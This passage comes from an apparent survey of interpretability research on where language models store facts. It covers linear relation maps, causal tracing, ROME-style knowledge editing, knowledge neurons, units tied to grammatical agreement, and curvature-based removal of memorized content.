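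These thresholds are averages over a whole relation, so they do not show how many mentions a model needs to learn a particular fact. OLMo-7B gave the right constellation for 84% of stars when the prompt included five examples, even though a star and its constellation co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The LRE for this relation had a causality score of just 44%. Merullo and colleagues also found that they could fit an LRE equally well with examples that the model got wrong. An LRE therefore seems to capture how a model handles a type of question much more than whether it knows a particular answer.

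Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link in OLMo 3 7B. Across 28 relations, faithfulness had a correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone. These figures are not directly comparable with 0.82, because the study used a different score, model, set of relations and type of correlation. The researchers found a better predictor by giving the model prompts of the form "France is known for" and using the Jacobian to list the words that each subject's hidden state made most likely. Although the list was made without reference to the relation, relations whose answers ranked higher in it tended to have more faithful LREs, with a correlation of 0.74. This suggests that LREs work best for facts that the subject's name already makes the model likely to produce.

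Rohweder and colleagues tested what each part of an LRE contributes, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which the model could name both cities. They combined the constant from the LRE for capitals with the βWs term from the LRE for largest cities. This combination gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the original LRE for capitals. This suggests that the constant mostly determines whether the output is a capital or a largest city, while the βWs term supplies information about the country.

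The LRE for capitals failed on ten countries. For example, it gave Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco, and Geneva for Switzerland. People often mention these cities together with those countries, so these are the errors one would expect from associations alone. The model itself answered correctly for all ten countries, so it must do something that the linear map leaves out.

Some of the scores also reflect flaws in the dataset. When the relation was the university a person attended, the model's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so an LRE could match it without identifying the university. Two relations about the years in which presidents were born or elected seemed perfectly faithful at first, because the model and the LRE both predicted a space before the number. After Rohweder and colleagues corrected this, the scores fell to 74% and 79%. Names can also cause errors, as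 when the star "rho01 Cnc" produced words about machine tools, for which CNC is a common abbreviation.

### Estimating what a model has read

If frequent relations have better LREs, the quality of an LRE should give some information about training text that a company keeps private. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression model that uses the quality of the LREs and the probability the language model gives to the right answer to estimate how often a name appears in the training text. Fitting the regression requires a language model whose training text is known. They fitted it on OLMo-7B and tested it on GPT-J, then did the reverse. The table shows how often the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count.

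| Basis of the estimate | Object, tested on GPT-J | Object, tested on OLMo | Subject and object together, GPT-J | Subject and object together, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements of LREs | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| Probability and accuracy of answers | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Always guessing the average | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

LREs clearly help to estimate how often an object such as "Australia" appeared in GPT-J's training text. How often a subject and object occurred together matters more to anyone investigating a particular fact, but in tests on OLMo, LREs estimated this hardly better than guessing the average. Individual estimates can be far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the regression predicted 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. Merullo and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions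 from the method alone.

### Readable information and the weights behind it

Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim about frequency, because they could not afford to retrain the models with different counts. Relations with frequent pairs also differ from the rest in other ways. Many are about countries, which are famous, few, and appear in a lot of varied text. Any of these differences might help produce a good linear map. Rohweder and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gottesman and colleagues, which found that co-occurrence predicts which facts a model acquires but does not fully explain how it learns them.

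A successful probe shows that information is present in a vector, but the model may never use it. In an extreme example, Louwerse and Zwaan's vectors contain a map of the United States, but the system they belong to never answers questions about geography. Cao and colleagues point out that language models may also not use the information a probe finds, and that they may do well on a task without the knowledge the probe looks for.

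The causality test for LREs gives more direct evidence of how a model works. Changing the subject's hidden state changes the model's answer, which is strong evidence that the state influences the answer. But a hidden state is temporary, and the embeddings, attention weights or feed-forward layers could each have supplied the link between Miles Davis and the trumpet. The matrix W doesn't help identify which of them did, because it summarizes the combined effect of all the later layers. Allen-Zhu and Li's transformers stored facts about as efficiently without feed-forward layers as with them, so two models might have very similar LREs and still store the same fact in different kinds of weights.

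## Interventions that try to locate a single fact

If a model answers "trumpet" when asked what Miles Davis plays, some of its weights must link Miles Davis to the trumpet. To find such weights, researchers change the trained network's hidden states or weights and check whether the answer changes. Much of this work starts with the feed-forward layers, because their formula closely resembles that of a memory.

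### Keys, values and neurons

A feed-forward layer adds W₂f(W₁h) to the hidden state h. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Mor Geva and colleagues pointed out that this is almost the same calculation as a lookup in a key-value memory. A key-value memory is a neural-network design that compares an input with a list of keys and returns a mixture of the corresponding values. In the feed-forward layer, each row of W₁ acts as a key, and the matching column of W₂ is its value. These keys and values are fixed weights, whereas the model computes attention's key and value vectors anew for each text.

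The layer takes the dot product of h with each key and applies f to get a coefficient. It then multiplies each value by its coefficient and adds up the results. If three keys have coefficients of 2, 0 and 0.5, the layer adds twice the first value and half the third to the hidden state. Researchers call a key-value pair a neuron. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the hidden state has numbers, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

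Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key responds to one or more patterns in the preceding text, and that its value makes the tokens that tend to follow more likely. For instance, a key might respond to sentences about French government, and its value might raise the probability of "Paris". This is a distributional account of what the layer contains, since it pairs contexts with the words that occur in them. It does not imply that each fact has its own neuron.

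In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Damai Dai and colleagues looked for neurons tied to particular facts. They gave BERT fill-in-the-blank prompts and scored each neuron by how strongly changes in its activation affected the probability of the right answer. They called the highest-scoring ones knowledge neurons. Suppressing these neurons weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. Dai and colleagues also made preliminary attempts to update and erase facts by modifying these neurons. They tested only fill-in-the-blank prompts and left open how the neurons interact and whether the model uses the same stored knowledge when it reasons.

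### Three runs on one prompt

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which searches hidden states instead of neurons. It runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save all its hidden states. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.

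In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the static embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise is about three times as large as the normal variation among embeddings. The prompt still indicates that the answer is a city, but the corrupted embeddings no longer identify the landmark, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.

The restored run uses the same noisy embeddings, but at one token and layer the researchers replace the hidden state with the one they saved from the clean run. The model then computes everything that follows from this mixture of damaged and undamaged states. If restoring that state raised the probability of "Seattle" from 0.001 to 0.401, its effect would be 0.40. Repeating the run for every token and layer gives a grid of effects.

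Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. An effect this far from the answer was a new discovery. States at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

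They then restored only what one type of layer had added to the hidden state. At the subject's last token, the feed-forward layers accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. In a further test, the researchers restored early hidden states but held the later feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. The early states then lost their effect, but they kept it when the researchers did the same with the attention outputs instead. This is good evidence that the middle feed-forward layers are important for recall once the model has read the whole name.

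The evidence is less precise about which layer is responsible. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) explains that one layer adds too little to bring the answer back, so experimenters restore the outputs of about ten neighbouring layers together. Results for the two types of layer therefore identify only a range of layers.

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve a subject's properties at the last token of its name, and that attention in higher layers copies the information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

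### Writing a new fact into one matrix

To test the proposal, Meng and colleagues tried to overwrite facts with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats W₂ alone as the memory. The key is now the whole vector f(W₁h), with one number per neuron, and the value is the layer's output. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this per-layer view with Geva and colleagues' per-neuron view. A layer has a fixed number of neurons, but infinitely many vectors can serve as keys to W₂.

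Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first computes a key k′ at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over about 50 short random texts that end with the name. It then searches for a value v′ by gradient descent, trying to find an output for the layer that makes the model answer "Paris". The search also penalizes changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower. Finally, ROME changes W₂, written here as W, so that k′ returns v′:

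W′ = W + (v′ − Wk′)(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ / (k′ᵀC⁻¹k′)

C is the covariance of the keys that ordinary text produces, and it describes which directions those keys usually point in. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. The change to W is called "rank-one" because it is one column multiplied by one row.

For a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and let k′ = (1, 0) and v′ = (0, 1). W returns (1, 0) for k′, so the error is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to the identity gives W′, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

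The new matrix returns (0, 1) for the key (1, 0), as intended. But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to return (0.6, 0.8), now returns (0, 1.4). Its dot product with k′ is 0.6, so its output changes by 0.6 times as much. An edit about the Space Needle can likewise alter answers about other landmarks if their keys overlap with the Space Needle's.

C can protect keys that occur often. Suppose that many keys in ordinary text point along (0.6, 0.8), so that C is ten times as large in that direction as at right angles to it. C then has rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76), and the same formula gives the last column of the table.

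| Key | Output before the edit | After, with C = identity | After, with (0.6, 0.8) common |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) |

The common key's output is now much closer to its old value, but the output for (0, 1), which the simpler edit left alone, has changed. Any edit to this matrix also changes the outputs for some other keys, and the formula shifts that damage toward keys that are less common in ordinary text.

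Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false statements to which the model assigns low probability before the edit. The table shows how often each method succeeded in GPT-2 XL. An edit succeeds on prompts about the edited fact if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one, and on prompts about similar subjects if the true answer stays more probable.

| Method (success in %) | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
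|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Editing knowledge neurons, a method designed for BERT, hardly worked on GPT-2. ROME's edits carried over to new wordings and did little harm to the model's output about similar subjects. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

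The edits work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" does not change the model's output when it is prompted for Seattle's iconic landmark, so changing the fact in both directions takes a second edit. This fits the reversal curse that Berglund and colleagues found in training.

There are also signs that a model recalls an edited fact differently from a learned one. Benz and colleagues looked at which tokens ranked highest in the hidden state after each layer of GPT-2 XL as it completed "Elon Musk was born in". Before the edit, the first token related to South Africa to enter the top ten was "Cape", at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the false answer "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. This is one example, but it suggests that ROME adds a strong new signal that bypasses the steps the model normally uses to recall a birthplace.

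Two later methods change how the edit is written. MEMIT inserts many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit allows only changes that preserve the outputs for a sample of existing keys (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*). If (0.6, 0.8) were the only protected key in the two-dimensional example, its output would stay exactly the same, and the output for (0, 1) would move further, to (0.75, 0.25). Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, derive ROME and AlphaEdit as opposite extremes of one formula, which balances accuracy on the new facts against preserving the outputs for old keys.

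### Enriching the subject, then extracting the answer

ROME's key depends on the subject, but a subject has many properties, so something else has to select the one requested in the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), by Geva and a different group of colleagues, gives an account of how models do this.

In the early layers, the model adds many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token. At "France", these might include Europe, wine, the euro and Paris. Attention at the end of the prompt then extracts the attribute that fits the relation. This order partly follows from the network's design. In "France has its capital in", the hidden state at "France" cannot use the word "capital", which comes later, so it has to hold attributes that fit several possible relations.

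Geva and colleagues tested whether attention only copies an answer that is already prominent. When the right attribute was the top token in what attention added at the end of the prompt, its average rank in the subject's hidden state was about 1,000. The attribute was present at the subject, but attention promoted it over hundreds of other tokens. When they replaced the subject's later hidden states with less enriched ones from early layers, attention extracted the right attribute up to 50% less often.

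On this account, at least two parts of the network help link France to Paris. Feed-forward layers supply associations with France, and attention picks one of them. Damage to either could make the model give the wrong capital, so the question of which weights contain the fact may not have a single answer. The account also fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that, in models trained on varied biographies, probes could extract a person's details from the hidden states at the person's name.

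### Recall by adding a vector

In word2vec, subtracting "France" from "Paris" and adding the result to "Japan" gives a vector near "Tokyo". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that large language models sometimes recall facts in a similar way. They tested models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters, using prompts with examples of the task, such as Poland paired with Warsaw. The models then had to complete the pattern for another item, such as China.

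For several tasks, including naming capitals, capitalizing words and forming the past tense, a key step was a simple addition to the hidden state, usually by a feed-forward layer. This is the most direct evidence that the geometry of distributional models plays a part in how a transformer recalls facts. The theory of word vectors explains why the difference between a country's vector and its capital's should be similar across countries, and here a model uses such a difference to produce an answer.

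If the added vector is the same for every country, it cannot contain the fact that China's capital is Beijing. It can only shift the hidden state from a country towards that country's capital, so the information that distinguishes China from Poland must already be in the state. Rohweder and colleagues found a similar pattern in their linear maps, where the constant mostly determined whether the output was a capital or a largest city.

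Vector addition reproduced GPT-J's answers less well than Hernandez and colleagues' LREs did, so it is not a general explanation of recall. Part of the reason may be that hidden states encode much more than meaning. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) gives the example of "boat", whose hidden state may also encode that the word is lowercase, starts with "b" and resembles "coat". The paper argues that word2vec-style arithmetic works only within the part of the hidden state that represents meaning. Merullo and colleagues' prompts also included examples of the relation to apply, and a model might work differently when answering an isolated question.

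### Whether tracing tells editors where to edit

Meng and colleagues tried ROME's edits at every layer and at several tokens. The edits that carried over best to new wordings were at the subject's last token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. They took this as confirmation that the model stores facts where causal tracing had indicated.

Both results were averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked whether they also agree for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knows, traced each one, and edited it at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit at layer 6 should work best for facts that trace to layer 6. But the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

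Many facts traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but edits within that range still worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages need some caution because ROME nearly always succeeded. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, some of them harder, with four editing methods. These tasks included erasing a fact, strengthening it and making the model produce it from a noisy subject like the one in causal tracing. Across all the combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.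 Tracing helped most when the edit used the same noisy input, but even then, always picking an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing result.

They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the other layers contribute. Every layer adds to the same hidden state, so a large enough addition at layer 6 can outweigh a correct answer added at layer 16. As they summarize it, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to. This resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but it undermines using edits to find out which layer the model actually used.

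Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended this point by studying truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, which are the separate attention calculations within its layers. An earlier method had used probes to choose 16 heads that seemed to encode whether an answer was true, then shifted their outputs to make the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this method and found that shifting the chosen heads worked far better than shifting 16 random ones, which looked like strong evidence that the chosen heads had a special role in truthfulness.

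They then replaced the simple shift with the best edit they could find by training. Random sets of heads now often did as well as the chosen ones, and both were about as good as fine-tuning the whole model. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Editing a single head was enough for five of them, none of which probes had picked out. So the earlier difference arose mostly because the simple shift happened to suit the chosen heads.

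Truthfulness is a broad behaviour, so the experiment gives no direct evidence of where a model stores the location of the Space Needle. But the same reasoning applies to ROME, which also finds its new value by optimization, searching for an output that will produce the desired answer. The success of that search shows that the rest of the network can respond to a signal from the edited location, but not that the signal normally comes from there.

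Tracing has difficulties of its own. Benz and colleagues built a tool for exploring edits and used it to trace the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL under three wordings:

| Prompt | Layer with the strongest effect |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

Tracing located a fact about the Space Needle at layer 18 with one wording of the prompt and at layer 14 with another. Benz and colleagues describe these as observations that need a larger study, and note that the results tended to fall in the same region. If several neighbouring layers have similar effects, a small change in the prompt could easily alter which one has the largest effect. Tracing would then be reasonably good at identifying the region but poor at identifying the specific layer.

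Word associations unrelated to the fact under study can complicate a trace. In one of their examples, the prompt contained "downtown", and the hidden state already favoured "Seattle" at layer 2 or 3, long before the layer that tracing identified. This early preference disappeared when they reworded the prompt to separate "downtown" from the answer. The model probably associates "downtown" with "Seattle" whether or not the sentence mentions the Space Needle.

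### What tracing can still establish

Park and Jo compared tracing and editing in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. They applied an edit at different layers and compared its success with the tracing effect at the same layer. In LLaDA the two rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded.

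The figure for LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues. Park and Jo used different sets of facts for tracing and editing and compared average patterns across the layers, so they could not test whether tracing a particular fact would help to edit it.

They also checked tracing against two methods that involve no editing. One used gradients to estimate how much each feed-forward output contributed to the answer. The other, an ablation, set the outputs of ten neighbouring feed-forward layers to zero. Both agreed closely with tracing, with correlations of at least 0.90 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. Dream's figure was therefore low because editing works across a wide range of layers, and it gives no reason to think that tracing picked the wrong ones.

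This supports the usual defence of tracing, which is that it finds where recall happens, not the best place to intervene. Hase and colleagues largely accept this defence. They write that tracing has helped reveal the role of feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, and that ROME works better there than at other tokens. The defence is reasonable, but it means giving up part of the original argument, because if tracing doesn't show where to edit, a successful edit cannot confirm that tracing found where a fact is stored.

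Locating where recall happens also doesn't identify the weights that store the fact. Tracing can show only that information about Seattle passes through a certain region. The ablation comes closer because it removes what particular layers contribute, but ten layers of a large model contain at least hundreds of millions of weights, which also process every other subject.

An edit in a good location can still fail for reasons unrelated to location. In Park and Jo's tests, MEMIT successfully edited 92% of the facts tested in LLaDA when the new answer was one token long, but only 27% when it was four tokens long. LLaDA fills in a long answer over several steps, and the edit had been optimized only for the first step. Editing the same layers but also optimizing for the intermediate steps raised success on four-token answers to 73%.

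### Whether text statistics predict these locations

The distributional hypothesis concerns patterns in text, not layers, attention or the last token of a name, and many different networks could learn the same patterns. But the learnability claim suggests what a memory inside such a network might contain.

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a construction by Alberto Bietti and colleagues that makes the connection explicit. The construction replaces the feed-forward layer with one matrix. For every pair of tokens v and u, the matrix contains the product of u's output vector and v's embedding, weighted by log P(u | v), the log-probability that u follows v. Because the embeddings are almost at right angles to each other, multiplying the matrix by v's embedding cancels nearly all the terms except those for v, which leaves a list of log-probabilities for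 the next token.

Since log P(u | v) equals the PMI of u and v plus log P(u), this matrix is close to a PMI table in a network's weights, except that it records which token comes first. So a transformer has a natural place to store co-occurrence statistics, though Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on transformers without feed-forward layers showed that it doesn't have to store them there.

Comparisons between models suggest that architecture and training determine the details of where these interventions have an effect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, traced facts in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and found the familiar effect in the middle feed-forward layers, but also a strong effect of attention in roughly the first five layers. Park and Jo saw a weaker version of this attention effect in Qwen2.5 and in Dream, whose developers started from Qwen2.5's weights, but reported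 none in Llama 3 or LLaDA. Paris is the capital of France in every model's training text, so explaining these results by text alone would require some other difference in the training data.

Diffusion models provide a sharper contrast because every position can use the text on both sides. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found that LLaDA's first attention layer moves the wording of the relation into the subject's position. This layer kept 84% of its effect when the subject's tokens could attend only to the relation words, but 21% when they could attend only to each other. The next eight feed-forward layers then look up the fact from the combined representation. A model that predicts the next token cannot do this for a relation that comes after the subject, so it enriches the subject first and selects an attribute later.

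LLaDA's key therefore changes with the wording of the question and with its direction, since LLaDA can also predict the subject from the object. When Guo and colleagues wrote edits that covered several partly masked versions of a statement in both directions, accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2%. Published editors for next-token models gained less than three points on the same test. The limits of an edit thus depend on how the model forms its keys.

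Despite these differences, Park and Jo's traces for LLaDA and Dream pointed to the same broad region as those for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the early and middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. Dream is weak evidence of a general pattern because it derives from Qwen2.5, but LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so facts can trace to this region without next-token prediction. However, all four models are transformers, and their training texts overlap in ways that nobody outside the companies can measure.

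Guo and colleagues' results are also a reason not to read too much into the region's exact boundaries. When they restored ten layers at a time in LLaDA, the effect peaked in the early layers and again around layers 18 to 25. When they tested one layer at a time, the later peak broke up into many small contributions. No single feed-forward layer had an effect above about 3%, but restoring the first nine layers together recovered 94% of the lost probability.

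Small and unusual models help separate the effects of architecture from those of language. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes a two-layer transformer trained on artificial facts. In tracing, its first feed-forward layer had a larger effect than its second, which is consistent with the results for GPT-2 XL, though "early" means little in a network of two layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies tracing and ROME to Mamba, a non-transformer language model without attention. The paper cites an idea from 1972 that any linear map can act as a key-value memory. ROME's formula therefore does not require a feed-forward layer, and being able to write a fact into a matrix is not evidence that training stored facts there.

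Training text does seem to influence the token at which a model recalls a fact. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models trained on varied biographies linked an employer to the person's name rather than to the whole preceding passage. A left-to-right model finishes reading the name at its last token, so varied text gives a reason to expect recall at that token, but no reason to expect the fact in layer 15 rather than layer 5.

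## Whether grammar, word meanings and facts use the same weights

Finding the layers that supply "Seattle" does not show whether those layers also hold grammar and word meanings. A better test is to apply the same method to both facts and grammar and compare the results. Researchers first have to decide what counts as separate storage, because the term can mean at least three things.

### Regions, directions and mechanisms

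Grammar and facts would have separate regions if they depended on different layers, attention heads or neurons. Someone could then delete the region for facts and leave grammar intact.

They could also use separate directions within the same matrices. Take a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and suppose that grammatical information always arrives as a multiple of (1, 1) and factual information as a multiple of (1, −1). The matrix is the sum of two simpler ones:

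- rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), which turn (1, 1) into (4, 4) and (1, −1) into (0, 0)
- rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which turn (1, −1) into (2, −2) and (1, 1) into (0, 0)

Subtracting the matrix with the negative entries removes the facts and leaves the grammar unchanged. But each of the four original weights was used for both, so a search for weights used only for facts would find none.

Two mechanisms are separate if they compute answers in different ways. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to find the subject and use its number to choose the verb. To continue "The capital of France is", it has to retrieve a word that isn't in the prompt. These two computations could run through the same neurons, and a single mechanism, such as looking up a value by its key, could serve grammar in some neurons and facts in others. Evidence about regions is therefore weak evidence about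 mechanisms, and vice versa.

### Two neurons for "this" and "these"

Grammar is convenient for such tests because linguists can write minimal pairs, in which two sentences differ in one respect and only one is grammatical. BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 English patterns, includes the pair "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used BLiMP to apply Dai and colleagues' search for knowledge neurons to grammar. They looked for the feed-forward neurons in BERT that most affected the probability of the right determiner.

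A search of BERT's 12 layers found one neuron in the tenth layer for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. It found another in the eleventh layer for most combinations of "this" or "that" with a noun. It found neither neuron for determiners of the opposite number. The neurons it found for facts were also in the top layers.

Switching off the plural neuron made "these" and "those" less probable. It had the same effect on "two", "both" and "several", which were not used to find the neuron, so the neuron seems to respond to grammatical number in general. But "scattered" also became less probable, and although that word occurs more often with plurals, it can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Switching off the neuron rarely changed BERT's choice. Accuracy on these minimal pairs fell from 100% to 94.8%, and on three related sets by 2.0 to 2.7 points.

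Niu and colleagues then used ROME to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is". The edited model still used plural verbs after "The pilots near the taxi drivers", so the edit had changed the verb for one subject without changing the rule of agreement. Edits to facts were similarly narrow. After an edit made the model say that people with a toothache should see a lawyer, it still said that people with "tooth pain" should see a dentist.

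"What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" (Niu et al., 2024) concludes that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", or patterns of word use, and that these are not knowledge. It also suggests that grammar and facts may depend on the same mechanism.

The experiments support only part of this. They compared which layers the neurons were in, not whether the same neurons served grammar and facts. The results are therefore evidence against grammar and facts occupying separate layers, but they provide little evidence about mechanisms. Determiners were also an unusually clear case. When the model had to choose a noun to fit the determiner, as in "that grocery store", the search found roughly 30 neurons each for singular and plural in BERT. In GPT-2, most of the neurons for this pattern were in the first layer.

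The layers could still contain knowledge. BERT has nearly 37,000 feed-forward neurons, and if information about grammatical number is spread over many of them, switching off one will seldom change the answer. The effect on "scattered" isn't a sign of error either, because a model trained to predict text should give plural nouns a higher probability than singular ones after that word. In Harris's terms, a preference like this and a grammatical rule are both differences in distribution.

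The narrow edits are evidence against knowledge only if knowing a fact requires accepting it when it is reversed or reworded. By that demanding definition, the models in Berglund and colleagues' experiments didn't know facts that they could state in one direction. A simpler reading is that the edit missed some of what the model uses to answer questions about teeth, though the experiment doesn't show where the rest is.

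### Units shared across types of agreement

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) did a broader survey in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, covering all 67 BLiMP patterns in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each pattern, they kept the 1% of units (single numbers in the hidden states) whose size differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers, that is 768 of 76,800 units.

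The selection of units was stable. When the researchers split the sentences for a pattern in half and searched each half separately, between 63% and 95% of the selected units were the same. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop for selected units ranged from 20.9 points in Google's Gemma 3 to 0.8 in a DeepSeek model.

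No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 grammatical patterns, which is evidence against a general grammar region, at least one made of single units. Tests of agreement did share units, however. Different tests of determiner-noun agreement shared 69% of their units on average, and tests of subject-verb agreement shared 40%. The overlap across types of agreement, including the agreement of "herself" with the noun it refers to, was 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other grammatical patterns.

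Kryvosheieva and colleagues also replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed a sentence's meaning but not its grammar. The units that responded to these substitutions overlapped by 13.3% with the agreement units. This is lower than the overlaps among types of agreement, and they take it as a sign that the agreement units mainly track grammar. But it is also higher than the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar, so by this measure agreement is closer to word choice than to other parts of syntax. That fits poorly with a boundary between grammar and word meaning.

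The study did not test factual knowledge, and the units it examined are in the hidden states, which many weights write to and read from. It therefore shows which units carry information about agreement while a model runs, but not which weights put it there. The researchers describe most of their analyses as correlational.

### Directions that few examples use

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for separation. The study, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, divided weight matrices into directions rather than regions, according to how many training examples seem to depend on each direction.

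Loss curvature measures how quickly a model's predictions get worse as its weights move away from their trained values. The loss is flat in a direction if shifting the weights that way barely worsens the predictions, and sharply curved if an equally large shift ruins them.

Earlier research linked memorized examples to sharp curvature, since a small change in the weights can break an exact recitation. But a direction that is sharp for one example can look flat when curvature is averaged over many. Suppose that, across 10,000 examples, one direction has a curvature of 1 for every example, so its average is also 1. Another has a curvature of 100 for a single example and 0 for the rest, so its average is only 0.01. Directions that look flat across the whole dataset are therefore likely to include those that serve only a few examples.

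A model has too many weights to calculate every curvature, so Merullo and colleagues approximated them. They ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B and recorded the vectors entering each feed-forward matrix and the gradients coming back, which indicate how the matrix's output should change to reduce the loss. The vectors and the gradients each have their own main directions. Pairing a direction from one set with a direction from the other gives a rank-one piece of the matrix, like the change that ROME makes, and the product of the two directions' eigenvalues estimates the piece's curvature. They kept enough of the most curved pieces to account for 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. They did this for two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

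| Type of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

On questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA, the edited model's accuracy fell from 78% to 65% when it had to answer without a source text. When the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page, accuracy on the same questions fell only from 76% to 72%. The edited model could still understand the questions and find the answers in a text, but it had lost some of the facts stored in its weights.

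The edit impaired arithmetic in a similarly specific way. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorized sums or calculated them with narrow but precise mechanisms. This uncertainty also matters for facts, because a rarely used direction does not necessarily store a memory.

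The damage to facts depended on the relation. Accuracy on countries' largest cities and bands' lead singers changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. The researchers ordered the relations by how linear they were in an earlier OLMo model, and that order only roughly follows frequency. Still, the result fits earlier results, since chief executives were also a hard case for the theory of word vectors and for linear maps.

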